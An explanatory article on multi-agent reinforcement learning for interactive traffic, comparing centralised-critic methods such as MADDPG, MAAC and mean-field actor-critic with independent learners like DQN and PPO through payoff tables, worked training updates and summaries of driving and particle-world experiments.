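# Centralised training with decentralised execution in interactive traffic: how it compares with independent learning

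## Interactive traffic as a learning problem, and two ways to train for it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to earn higher scores over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment. It suits road traffic because a driver who wants to merge or turn across oncoming cars has to act on a guess about what the other drivers will do, while they do the same.

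Researchers train simulated cars to drive in interactive traffic in two main ways. In independent learning, each car learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), a network used only during training receives the other cars' observations and actions, but the policy that drives each car still uses only that car's own observations. Researchers disagree about whether CTDE produces better drivers.

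### Three scenes

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in SMARTS, a driving simulator from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, on three traffic scenes of increasing difficulty. On the two-way road, cars start at opposite ends and must drive straight to the other end without hitting anything. In the double merge, taken from earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, cars enter a shared stretch of road on one side and must leave on the other, weaving through cars that may be changing lanes in the opposite direction. A car that finds no gap ends up on the wrong road, or stops just before the split and waits. At the unprotected intersection, cars arrive from any of four roads and leave by another, with no signal to hold back cross traffic.

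Each car in training has its own mission, with a set start and goal. The harder version of each scene adds social vehicles, which are simulated cars that do not learn. SUMO, a standard traffic simulator, controls them.

Zhou and colleagues built SMARTS because they thought the self-driving cars of the time avoided interaction instead of handling it. They cited 2018 figures from California, where 57% of crashes involving autonomous cars were rear-endings and 29% were sideswipes, all by other vehicles, and they blamed the autonomous cars' caution. The figures are old, and a rear-end crash doesn't by itself show that the car in front was too timid. But the complaint does reflect the trade-off in all three scenes between the risk of going and the drawbacks of waiting.

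### The scene as a game

The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including every vehicle's position, speed and destination. Each car has access only to an *observation*, the part of the state that its sensors deliver. In the SMARTS experiments, the observation consisted of three consecutive frames. Each frame held the car's speed, steering and distance from the lane centre; the relative position of its goal; the distance, speed and position of up to eight neighbours; and a grey-scale image of the road from above. The observation did not include the neighbours' destinations, which are often what a driver most wants to know at a junction.

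The *action* is what the car does next. Zhou and colleagues allowed four: keep lane, slow down, turn left, turn right. The *reward* is the score for one step. SMARTS supplies the distance covered along the car's route as the raw signal, and experimenters can add terms for events such as a collision or leaving the road. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

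G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a crash that costs 10 points three steps from now weighs −10 × 0.729, or −7.29, in the present decision.

A *policy*, also called an actor, is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a car has observed into an action or a probability for each action. Amato (2024) warns in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory. Three stacked frames give a car a very short memory, enough to tell whether an approaching vehicle is braking.

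A *critic* is a second network that estimates the return. Suppose the critic expects a return of 4 for a car standing at the junction. The car pulls out, receives a reward of 1, and from its new position the critic expects 5. With γ = 0.9 the move has turned out to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 1.5 better than expected, so the training step makes pulling out more likely in situations of that kind. Once training ends, the critic has no further job and only the policy drives. (Some algorithms, DQN among them, keep no separate policy and simply take the action with the highest estimated return.)

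Interactive traffic can be modelled as a partially observable stochastic game, which consists of several cars, a state that none of them fully observes, a rule for how the state changes under everyone's actions, and a reward function for each car. Much of the theory covers a narrower case. Amato writes about cooperative learning, in which all agents receive one joint reward, and notes that this is a subclass of the general game. With a joint reward, the best set of policies is the one with the highest value for the team. Cars with separate missions have no common score to maximise, and what is best for one car depends on the policies of the others, so a result proved for teams does not automatically hold at a junction.

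### Two cars at a crossroads

A small example shows what happens when each car has its own reward. Cars A and B reach a crossroads at the same moment, and each either goes or waits. Each cell of the payoff table lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A does better by going (3 against 0). If B goes, A does better by waiting (1 against −10). The same holds for B, so the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither car gains by changing its choice alone. In one, A goes and B waits, and in the other, B goes and A waits. Both cars do better in either equilibrium than in a crash or a standoff, but each gets 3 if it is the one that goes and only 1 if it waits. The game is called *mixed-motive* because the cars' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

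There is a third equilibrium, in which the cars randomise. Let q be the probability that B goes. Going is then worth −10q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 13q to A, and waiting is worth q. These are equal at q = 3/14, about 21%. If both cars go with that probability, neither can do better by switching, but they both wait about 62% of the time, crash almost 5% of the time, and earn about 0.21 each on average. A traffic light that picked one car at random to go would give each of them an average of 2, and neither would have a reason to disobey it.

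In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) analyse the closely related game of Chicken, in which two vehicles on a collision course each stay or leave. It too has two equilibria that the drivers rank differently and a third in which they randomise, and a shared signal again raises the average payoff. They call the difficulty equilibrium selection, because several stable outcomes exist and the rules of the game don't determine which one the learners should reach.

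### Why the ground moves during training

Neither car knows the payoff table when training starts. A learns the value of each action by trying it, and the results depend on how B behaves at the time. Suppose B goes 10% of the time early on. Going is then worth 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 to A and waiting only 0.1, so A learns to go more often. B learns the same, because A also goes 10% of the time at first. By the time both go half the time, going is worth 3 − 6.5 = −3.5 and waiting 0.5, so both start to go less often. The junction and A's observation have not changed, but the value of going has dropped by more than five points because B was learning too. This change in a learner's environment, caused by other learners changing their behaviour, is called *non-stationarity*.

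Albrecht and colleagues point out that a lone learner has a milder version of this problem, since its estimates of future reward shift as its own policy improves. With several learners, the environment itself appears to change. From A's side, the probability of the next state is an average over B's possible actions, weighted by B's current policy, which keeps changing. Algorithms that learn from stored experience have a further problem, because A may keep training on episodes in which it went and collected 3 long after B has stopped giving way. The usual conditions under which single-agent methods provably converge are no longer sufficient, and Albrecht and colleagues report that the known convergence guarantees hold only in restricted games and mostly for specific algorithms.

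Social vehicles on a fixed script cause none of this. They make the road uncertain, but the probabilities don't change. They bring a different risk. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), work that treats driving as a single-vehicle problem leads to self-centred and possibly aggressive strategies. At the crossroads, for example, a car that trains only among drivers who yield nine times out of ten will learn to go.

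Non-stationarity and conflict are also separate problems. If A always knew B's current probability of going, changes in that probability would no longer mislead A, but both cars would still be competing for the reward of 3.

### Who receives what

The training methods differ in what each network receives during training and what each car has to work with on the road.

| | Critic, in training | Policy, in training and on the road |
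|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | the car's own observations, actions and rewards | the car's own observations |
| CTDE | also other cars' observations or actions, or the full state | the car's own observations |
| Full central control | everything | all cars' observations; one policy chooses every car's action |

In *independent learning*, each car runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other cars as part of the environment. At the crossroads, A's critic holds two numbers, one for going and one for waiting, each averaged over the actions B took. Under CTDE, a *centralised critic* also receives B's action, so it can hold four numbers for A, one for each combination of actions in the table. A's policy has the same form under both methods, so the trained cars carry the same equipment.

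Full central control would remove the crossroads problem, because a single controller would send one car and hold the other. Driving research mostly uses it as a point of reference, for reasons that Albrecht and colleagues set out. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cars, so ten cars with four actions each already have 4¹⁰, or over a million, combinations. The controller also needs a single score, and it isn't obvious how to combine separate rewards into one. If it adds them up, the two good outcomes at the crossroads both total 4, so the score doesn't reflect who goes first. Cars on a real road also can't be expected to send one another their full camera and sensor data in real time.

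CTDE requires pooled information only during a separate training phase, which a simulator readily provides. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, call it the dominant model in current research and applications, but note that central training infrastructure may not be feasible where systems are fully distributed or data are private.

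Zhou and colleagues sort driving systems into levels from M0, fixed rules without learning, to M5, where cars learn how their manoeuvres affect traffic as a whole. The two main methods are M1, independent learning, and M3, where cars exchange information during training but not on the road. At M2, a car learns to predict its neighbours from its own observations, for example how likely they are to yield given how they have driven over the past few seconds. At M4, the cars at one junction learn as a group towards an equilibrium. The levels differ in both the information shared in training and the aim of the training, though in principle either could change without the other.

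### Sharing a network is not sharing a view

*Parameter sharing* means using one network for all cars, with each car feeding in its own observation. This reduces the number of weights to train and lets every car's experience improve the same network. Parameter sharing by itself doesn't bring one car's observation into another car's estimate, so it is a separate choice from whether critics receive joint information.

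Sharing a policy has a drawback at the crossroads. If A and B run the same policy and their observations look identical, both go with the same probability p, and each can expect a reward of 4p − 14p². This is highest at p = 1/7, where each car gets 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with an average of 2 for taking turns. If the observations differ so that one car can tell it is coming from the right, a shared network can learn "go if you come from the right" and achieve the average of 2. Observations at real junctions usually differ in this way. Albrecht and colleagues describe the common remedy of adding an index number to each agent's observation, but caution that in practice this may not be enough for one network to represent several distinct strategies.

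Researchers disagree about whether parameter sharing counts as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) or as independent learning. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) says he knows of no formal definition of CTDE. He takes a wide view and counts any centralised information or coordination during learning, including shared network weights. On this view, independent PPO, in which each agent's policy learns from a critic with only local input, becomes a CTDE method once the agents share parameters. Zhou and colleagues' diagram of training paradigms instead puts parameter sharing under "fully decentralized". Albrecht and colleagues run an independent actor-critic algorithm with and without shared parameters and call it independent in both cases. Researchers also disagree about how to classify CommNet, in which agents pass learned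 messages to one another. Zhou and colleagues list it as fully centralised, whereas Donatus and colleagues describe its execution as decentralised, provided the agents can communicate in real time.

The disagreement can change how a result is interpreted. Suppose cars trained with independent PPO and one shared network outperform cars trained with a centralised critic. By Amato's definition, one CTDE method has outperformed another, while by that of Zhou and colleagues, decentralised training has outperformed centralised training. When the question is how much pooled information helps, the relevant distinction is what the critic receives as input. By that distinction, independent PPO is a form of independent learning whether or not the cars share a network. An experiment that changes both the critic's input and the sharing of networks can't show which change made the difference.

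## The case for a critic that sees every car: MADDPG, MAAC and mean-field actor-critic

Supporters of centralised critics argue that a car observing only the positions and speeds of nearby cars lacks much of the information that determines what happens in the next few seconds. They argue that a critic given this information during training can help train a better driving policy.

### What a car cannot see

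The most obvious thing a car doesn't know is where the other cars are going. Yan, König and Burgard (2024), in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, trained cars to ease congestion at merges, junctions and lane drops. As on a real road, a car could not observe the others' destinations and could only guess them from turn signals. A car also doesn't know the others' next actions, because all the cars choose at the same moment. Nor can it observe every car. In these experiments a car received no information about vehicles more than 50 or 100 metres away, depending on the setting, and on a real road a lorry can hide a much closer car.

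Drivers may also lack information about each other's temperament, which a simulator represents as a number. SUMO stores an assertiveness value for each driver, which sets how small a gap the driver will accept when changing lanes. Other drivers cannot read this value from the car's position and speed. Yan and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.1 for the self-driving cars, gave them gentler acceleration and braking, and removed their tendency to change lanes to gain speed. They then simulated a busy on-ramp where 80% of the cars were of this cautious kind, with no learned policy in control. Only about 30% of the vehicles on the ramp got through.

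Outcomes look random to a car that lacks such facts. Suppose B goes half the time at the crossroads from the payoff table. A pulls out in what looks like the same situation each time, but gets 3 when B waits and −10 when B goes. The average is −3.5, and each result is 6.5 points away from it. An independent critic can learn only that average, while a critic that also receives B's action can learn the two values separately, which leaves no unexplained variation. B's destination matters in the same way. A can safely pull out if B turns off before reaching A's path, but not if B drives straight on, and B's position and speed may be identical in both cases.

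*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) argues that an agent's reward usually depends on the actions of many agents, so rewards vary widely for a learner that considers only its own action, and its training signal is noisy.

How much of the gap a critic fills depends on the information its designers give it. A critic that pools the observations of all the learning cars in SMARTS also gets their destinations, since each car's observation includes its own goal. Social vehicles contribute no observations, so the critic doesn't receive their destinations or temperaments unless the designers add them from the simulator's records. Yan and colleagues' critic receives only the position, heading, speed, turn signal, type and travel time of every vehicle on the map. This includes cars beyond sensing range, but not any vehicle's destination or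 assertiveness.

### Once the critic has every action

Lowe and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm called MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. They motivate it with an identity:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π′₁, …, π′_N)

Here s is the present state, s′ the next state, aᵢ the action of car i, πᵢ its policy, and π′ᵢ any other policy it might have had. The identity means that, once the state and all the cars' actions are given, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the policies that chose those actions. If A accelerates and B brakes, the two cars end up in the same places whether B braked out of caution or because it was trying a random action during training.

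At the crossroads, the average value of going dropped as B learned, but the four entries in the payoff table did not change. A critic that estimates each entry separately therefore has fixed values to learn.

The identity also keeps old experience usable. Many algorithms store past events in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. For an independent learner, those records go stale as B's behaviour changes. If each record includes B's action, "A went, B waited, A received 3" remains accurate for that combination of actions even after B has stopped giving way.

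The identity holds for the full state, but the learning cars' pooled observations may not capture that state, for example when none of them can see a social vehicle. The identity also covers only one step, while the return includes rewards from many later steps, which depend on the other cars' policies. A ten-second merge has a hundred steps if each lasts a tenth of a second. So even a critic that sees every car's current action has to track the other cars' learning to some extent, and MADDPG needs a way to do this.

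### How MADDPG trains a car

In MADDPG, each car i has a policy μᵢ, which turns its own observation oᵢ into an action, and a critic Qᵢ, which takes the pooled observations x and the actions of all the cars. Each critic is trained on its own car's reward, so the rewards can conflict, which makes MADDPG a candidate for mixed-motive traffic. Lowe and colleagues contrast this with COMA, a method from the same period that trains a single critic for a team.

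Every record in the buffer holds the pooled observations before and after a step, all the actions and all the rewards. To train the critic of car i, the program draws a batch of records and computes a target for each:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N), where a′ⱼ = μ′ⱼ(o′ⱼ) for every car j

It then adjusts the critic to shrink the average of (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − yᵢ)². The primes on Q′ and μ′ denote *target networks*, slowly updated copies of the critic and the policies. They move only 1% of the way towards the current versions at each update, so that the target yᵢ doesn't jump every time the critic changes. The program computes the next actions a′ⱼ from the target copies of every car's policy instead of taking them from the buffer, so the critic keeps up with what the other cars have learned.

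The policy then improves by following the critic's slope:

∇J ≈ average of ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, a_N), at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The slope of Qᵢ with respect to the car's own action shows how to change that action to raise the estimated return. The slope of μᵢ with respect to the network's weights shows how to change the weights to produce that change in action. Their product is the training signal.

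### One update for two merging cars

*A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos, 2021) applies MADDPG to a highway on-ramp. Each car's policy receives six numbers: the position and speed of the car itself, of the car ahead on its own road, and of the car ahead on the other road. A roadside coordinator passes these between cars within a 90-metre zone. The policy outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². The critic takes the six inputs and the acceleration of every car, which makes 14 numbers for two cars.

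Suppose car 1 is on the highway and car 2 is on the ramp, and both will reach the merge at about the same time. In one stored record, car 1 accelerates at 1 m/s² and car 2 at 2 m/s², and their rewards are 0.8 and −1. The numbers are invented, except γ = 0.95, the value Lowe and colleagues used. Car 2's update then runs as follows.

1. The slow copies of both policies take the observations recorded after the step, each its own car's six numbers, and output the next accelerations, say 0.5 for car 1 and −1 for car 2.
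2. Car 2's slow critic takes the twelve later observation numbers and these two accelerations and outputs −3. The target is −1 + 0.95 × (−3) = −3.85.
3. Car 2's current critic takes the twelve earlier numbers and the accelerations that the cars actually carried out, and outputs −1.85. That is 2 points too high, so the training step lowers it.
4. Car 2's current policy takes its six earlier numbers and outputs 1.8. The program puts 1.8 into the critic in place of the recorded 2, and leaves car 1's recorded acceleration of 1 as it was.
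5. Suppose the critic's estimate at that point falls by 0.6 for every extra 1 m/s² from car 2. The program changes the weights of car 2's policy so that it accelerates a little less when it receives these six numbers.
6. The slow copies move 1% towards the current networks.

Car 1 goes through the same steps with its own critic and reward of 0.8. Its slope may well point the other way, in which case car 1 learns to press on while car 2 learns to hold back. The procedure never adds the two rewards together.

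Nakka and colleagues trained for 15,000 episodes, during which rewards fluctuated but rose. In a demonstration with one car on each road, the ramp car slowed to let the highway car through and then sped up. Eight cars also merged without touching. MADDPG learned an orderly merge in these runs, but the conditions were favourable because every car in the zone was a learner and received the others' data by radio even while driving.

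The first step of the update needs the other cars' policies, which a simulator can supply. Where they aren't available, Lowe and colleagues let each agent learn to approximate the others' policies from their recorded behaviour. In a task with one speaker and one listener, agents using these approximations succeeded as often as agents using the true policies, although the approximations were far from perfect.

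MADDPG also had its clearest advantage on that task. The listener has to move to one of three coloured landmarks, and only the speaker is told which. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time with MADDPG, 32.0% with DDPG (the same algorithm with an independent critic for each agent) and 24.8% with DQN. The independent listeners learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle. Lowe and colleagues think this happens because the training signal is inconsistent, since the speaker is penalised for naming the right colour if the listener goes the wrong way.

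The MADDPG experiments took place in flat arenas with a handful of moving discs. In one task, a speaker had a dedicated channel to one listener, which has no close counterpart among ordinary drivers. A navigation task is more like traffic, because the agents must spread out over several landmarks without bumping into each other. MADDPG's advantage over DDPG was smaller in that task. Its agents ended up only slightly closer to the landmarks, though with two agents they collided little more than half as often.

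Lowe and colleagues also recognised that agents trained with their method against the same rivals can overfit to those rivals' behaviour and fail when it changes. They therefore trained two or three sub-policies per agent and picked one at random for each episode. In competitive games, these ensembles beat agents with a single policy.

### Choosing from a short list of manoeuvres

MADDPG trains each actor using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. That gradient exists for a continuous action such as acceleration, but the SMARTS cars choose among four discrete manoeuvres, including "slow down" and "turn left". MADDPG therefore needs a workaround, which Lowe and colleagues used for discrete messages and Iqbal and Sha (2018) describe for discrete movements in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

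The policy outputs a score for each manoeuvre. The program adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result might be 0.03 for keeping lane, 0.90 for slowing down, 0.05 for turning left and 0.02 for turning right. Slowing down gets most of the weight, but the weights vary smoothly with the scores, so they have a slope again. This technique is called the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, after the type of noise and the function it uses. Its drawback is that the slope is calculated for a blend of manoeuvres that no car can carry out.

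### The cost of a longer list

Amato notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though many later methods adopted its centralised critic. One reason to look for something better is that the critic's input grows with the number of cars. With seven numbers per car, each of nine cars needs its own critic with 63 inputs. Lowe and colleagues name this growth as a downside of their method. The number of situations to learn about grows much faster than the input. Nine cars with four manoeuvres each have 4⁹, or 262,144, joint actions, and a training run visits only some of them in any given traffic situation. In 2025, Donatus and colleagues still listed scalability and non-stationarity among the field's open problems.

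A driver at a junction doesn't give every car equal attention, and most successors to MADDPG try to exploit this. They differ in how they determine which cars matter.

### MAAC: weighting the other cars

Iqbal and Sha let the critic learn the weights. Their method is called MAAC, for multi-actor-attention-critic. (The same four letters appear in other work as a label for a MADDPG variant with discrete actions, which is a different algorithm.) The critic for car i has the form

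Qᵢ(o, a) = f(own information, xᵢ), where xᵢ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … over all the other cars

A small network encodes every other car's observation and action as a vector, vⱼ. Learned matrices turn car i's encoding into a "query" and car j's into a "key". The product of the two is car j's score, and a softmax over the other cars' scores gives the weights αⱼ. If three other cars score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%.

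The size of the input stays fixed because xᵢ is a sum. If each vⱼ has 32 entries, xᵢ has 32 entries for any number of cars. MAAC runs four such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that they can focus on different cars. All the cars' critics share these matrices, even if the cars' rewards conflict. Iqbal and Sha justify the sharing on the grounds that estimating several agents' returns is a set of related prediction tasks, for which the critics can learn common features.

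MAAC also changes how a car gets credit for an action. It subtracts a baseline, which is the average value of the car's own possible actions while the other cars' actions stay as they are:

advantage of aᵢ = Qᵢ(o, (aᵢ, others' actions)) − Σ π(a′ | oᵢ) × Qᵢ(o, (a′, others' actions))

Suppose A goes half the time at the crossroads. When B waits, going is worth 3 to A and waiting is worth 0, so the baseline, which is their average, is 1.5 and going gets an advantage of +1.5. When B goes, going is worth −10 to A and waiting is worth 1, so the baseline is −4.5 and going gets −5.5. If B does something that raises A's return by the same amount whatever A does, the baseline rises by that amount too, and A's action gets no credit for it. In the discrete version, the critic outputs a value for every one of the car's own actions at once, so the program can compute the baseline exactly.

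MAAC also differs from MADDPG in the policy update. In the fourth step of the two-car example, car 1's acceleration came from the buffer and may have reflected an old policy that car 1 no longer used. Iqbal and Sha warn that agents trained this way may fail to coordinate with one another's current behaviour. At this step, MAAC instead samples every car's action from that car's current policy.

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on three tasks, two of them new, in a particle world like the one Lowe and colleagues used. In a treasure-collecting task with partly shared rewards, MAAC beat a version of MADDPG with the same underlying learning algorithm by 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. In the other new task, four rovers that can't see their surroundings each depend on messages from one of four towers, and the pairs change at random every episode. MADDPG did well with eight agents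 but got worse as the number of agents grew, while MAAC did not. The rovers' critics learned to put most of their weight on the right tower without labels identifying it.

Independent DDPG did surprisingly well in the treasure task, which weakens the case for a centralised critic. Iqbal and Sha suggest that each agent's own observation was enough to predict its reward fairly well, so information about the others added little. In the rover task, where the reward depended on one particular partner, independent DDPG failed completely. Driving can resemble either task, depending on the scene. On a quiet two-way road, a car's own observation predicts most of what will happen, while at a junction with cross traffic the outcome may depend on one particular vehicle.

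### Mean-field actor-critic: one average neighbour

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) applies mean-field theory from physics, which replaces the many separate influences on a particle with one average influence. The critic receives the state, the car's own action and the average action of its neighbours.

The derivation starts from an assumption. The value of a joint action to car j is the average of pairwise terms, one for each of its n neighbours k:

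Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) = (1/n) Σₖ Q(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

Each action is a row of zeros with a single 1. If the four manoeuvres are keep lane, slow down, turn left and turn right, "slow down" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The average of the neighbours' rows, ā, lists the share of neighbours that took each action. If four of eight neighbours keep lane, two slow down, one turns left and one turns right, ā is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). Each neighbour's action equals this average plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ, and the deviations add up to zero because ā is the average.

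A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by its value, its slope and its curvature there, gives for each neighbour

Q(s, aⱼ, aₖ) = Q(s, aⱼ, ā) + slope × δₖ + ½Rₖ

where Rₖ collects the effect of curvature. Averaging over the neighbours makes the slope terms vanish, because the deviations add up to zero. What remains is

(1/n) Σₖ Q(s, aⱼ, aₖ) = Q(s, aⱼ, ā) + (1/2n) Σₖ Rₖ

Yang and colleagues drop the last term and keep Q(s, aⱼ, ā). To bound the error, they assume that Q is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most M per unit of change in the action. Each Rₖ then lies between −2M and 2M, so the total error is at most M in either direction. If Q is linear in the neighbour's action, the error is zero. They also assume that the neighbours are alike (homogeneity) and that interactions are local, so the individual errors tend to cancel out. Without those two assumptions,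 the worst-case error doesn't shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

With nine cars, the critic now takes the other cars' actions as four averaged numbers instead of distinguishing 262,144 joint actions. The actor-critic version trains each policy as usual, by raising the probability of actions to which this critic assigns a high value. Yang and colleagues also built a Q-learning version without a separate policy network, in which a car's choice depends on its neighbours' average action from the previous step. The car therefore needs to observe that average on the road as well as in training.

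Yang and colleagues prove that mean-field Q-learning converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium, but the proof relies on a strong condition. At every stage of training, the equilibrium must either be the best possible outcome for every agent at once or be a saddle point, where no agent loses if the others depart from it. The crossroads game meets neither requirement. When A goes and B waits, B would be better off with the roles reversed, and if B departs from this equilibrium by going, A's payoff drops from 3 to −10. The equilibrium in which both cars randomise also fails. Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm seemed to converge without the condition in their experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence at a junction.

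Yang and colleagues' experiments favour the mean-field method when there are many agents. In one, up to 1,000 agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 9 and try to bring the total close to a target, which the paper likens to traffic controllers deciding how many vehicles to send onto a main road. With 100 agents, every algorithm did well. With 500 and 1,000, only the two mean-field versions learned anything, and a MADDPG variant failed along with the independent learners. However, this task is ideal for averaging because the reward depends only on the total, which is exactly the average action multiplied by the number of agents.

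Results were more mixed in a battle game with 64 agents on each side. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, and mean-field actor-critic beat ordinary actor-critic, but independent Q-learning did far better than mean-field actor-critic. Yang and colleagues attribute this to learning from a replay buffer, which the actor-critic versions lacked. So the choice of base algorithm mattered more in that game than the extra information did.

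### What an average leaves out

Suppose the car ahead of A brakes at 4 m/s² while the car behind A accelerates at 4 m/s². Both cars are about to close in on A, but their average acceleration is zero, the same as if both were driving at constant speed.

The one-hot coding avoids this failure, because one "brake" and one "accelerate" give shares of a half each, while two cruising cars give a different average. But it can't distinguish the squeeze from its mirror image, in which the car ahead pulls away and the car behind drops back. The mirror image is much safer, but its average is identical.

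This loss doesn't appear in the error bound, because the bound compares the mean-field value with the average of the pairwise terms. The pairwise formula uses the same function for every neighbour, so swapping two neighbours' actions leaves the average unchanged, and the information about who did what is lost before the Taylor expansion begins. Suppose eight cars surround A at the crossroads, and seven wait while one goes. With A's payoffs from the table, the average of the pairwise terms for going is (7 × 3 − 10)/8, or about 1.4, so going looks attractive. But if the one moving car is about to cross A's path, the real payoff is −10. The state includes the positions of all the cars, but it doesn't identify which one is going.

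Iqbal and Sha effectively tested this by fixing MAAC's weights so that every other agent counted equally. The equal-weight version did about as well as the full one in the treasure and navigation tasks, where agents share most rewards. It did poorly in the rover task, where one partner matters, even though its critic averages encodings of both observation and action and so retains more information than a plain average of actions would.

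Another option is to keep the nearest cars separate and drop the rest, and Lowe and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017. In *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) tried this with MADDPG-K, a version of MADDPG in which each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of only the K closest agents, listed in order of distance. The critic's size no longer depends on the number of agents. The ordering also preserves information about which agent is which that averaging loses, because the first place in the list always belongs to the nearest agent.

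With K = 2, Jensen and Goppelsroeder compared it with ordinary MADDPG in particle worlds of three to nine agents. In the cooperative task of spreading out over landmarks, it earned equal or higher rewards at every size. Its lead was largest with five agents and then shrank, and they expect the full critic to overtake it at some larger number. In the two adversarial tasks, they found no clear difference in final performance. These worlds did not simulate driving, and distance may be a poor guide in traffic, where the nearest vehicle may be parked at the kerb while the one that matters is approaching at speed from 80 metres away. Jensen and Goppelsroeder note that any other measure could replace distance, and time until two paths cross would be a natural one for a junction.

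### When cars enter and leave

MADDPG's critic has one input slot per car. If the critic was built for nine cars, there is no slot for a tenth that drives into the scene, and when a car leaves, its slot holds nothing meaningful. Yang and colleagues did not test MADDPG in their battle game because agents could die partway through, which leaves the same empty slots.

Slots still work well where the set of agents is fixed. *HALight* (2026) describes a system for controlling traffic signals that often lack data from some lanes. Its critic concatenates the local features of every signal in the network, including the messages that the signals generate for one another. The set of signals stays the same throughout an episode, so the length of this input never changes.

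When agents leave, one fix is to fill their slots with a fixed dummy observation, called an absorbing state. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) advises against it. As the maximum number of these placeholders grew, training needed more experience, and critics that used attention performed better and coped with more variation in the number of agents. The paper also points out that an agent's action can have consequences after the agent has left, and training has to trace them back to that agent. In traffic, for example, a car can force its way through a junction and leave a jam behind it.

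Yan and colleagues built their driving critic on attention. They set a maximum number of vehicles for the scene and give each vehicle slot eight numbers and a flag that shows whether a vehicle is present. The attention layers skip empty slots. After two of these layers, the critic adds up the vectors of all the vehicles, so the result has the same length however many there are, and turns that sum into a single value for the scene. The policy network receives the same data, but its mask stops each car from attending to anything outside its sensing range. All the self-driving cars share one policy.

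This means the program doesn't need to keep a list of agents, which suits a road where new cars arrive throughout the simulation. With traffic of 2,500 vehicles an hour into a four-to-one lane drop, 62.3% of the vehicles got through without any special control, and 84.5% got through when 80% of the cars followed the learned policy and had a sensing range of 100 metres.

Yan and colleagues also tried letting the policy itself see every car while driving, with the critic unchanged, but this often didn't help. At a three-way junction with 2,500 vehicles an hour and 40% self-driving cars, 60.6% of vehicles got through under the full-view policy and 68.1% under the local one. They suspect that information about distant cars made learning harder and was of little use. The result weakens the assumption that more information about other cars always helps, though the experiment didn't test the critic.

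All the self-driving cars share a single reward, based on how many vehicles leave the scene and how long they spent in it, so the critic needs to estimate only one value for the whole scene. Cars competing for the same gap would each need their own value, as in MADDPG and MAAC.

Later driving work keeps the varying list of cars and looks for better ways to condense it. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (2025), on connected and automated vehicles, defines the pooled observation over whichever vehicles are present at each moment. It argues that a compact description of how the vehicles interact is necessary because the number of joint actions explodes. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) starts from MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, and finds it inadequate when human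 drivers share the road. Self-driving cars can cooperate with each other but can only observe and react to human drivers, and a plain MAPPO policy doesn't explicitly model either relationship. The proposed strategy therefore relies on the critic but also changes the policy, and it changes the reward to direct training towards the most difficult interactions.

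## The case for independent learners: DQN, PPO and one policy shared by all cars

In the largest driving experiments of 2025 and 2026, the cars were independent learners that all shared one network, without the pooled critics of MADDPG and its successors. Supporters of independent learning take these runs as evidence that a simple method doesn't need pooled information if it gets enough simulated driving.

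The term "independent learner" covers algorithms that use experience in nearly opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues included two of them, DQN and PPO, in their SMARTS comparison.

### DQN and its store of old experience

DQN (deep Q-network) trains one network to estimate the return of every action open to the car. In SMARTS, the network takes a car's observation and outputs an estimate for each of four manoeuvres, and the car picks the one with the highest estimate. During training, the car sometimes tries a random manoeuvre instead, so that the network also gets data on manoeuvres with low current estimates.

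As Amato sets out, the program stores each step as a record of what the car observed (o), what it did (a), the reward (r) and what it observed next (o′). It then draws random records from this replay buffer and computes a target for each:

y = r + γ max Q⁻(o′, a′), taking the maximum over the car's own next actions a′

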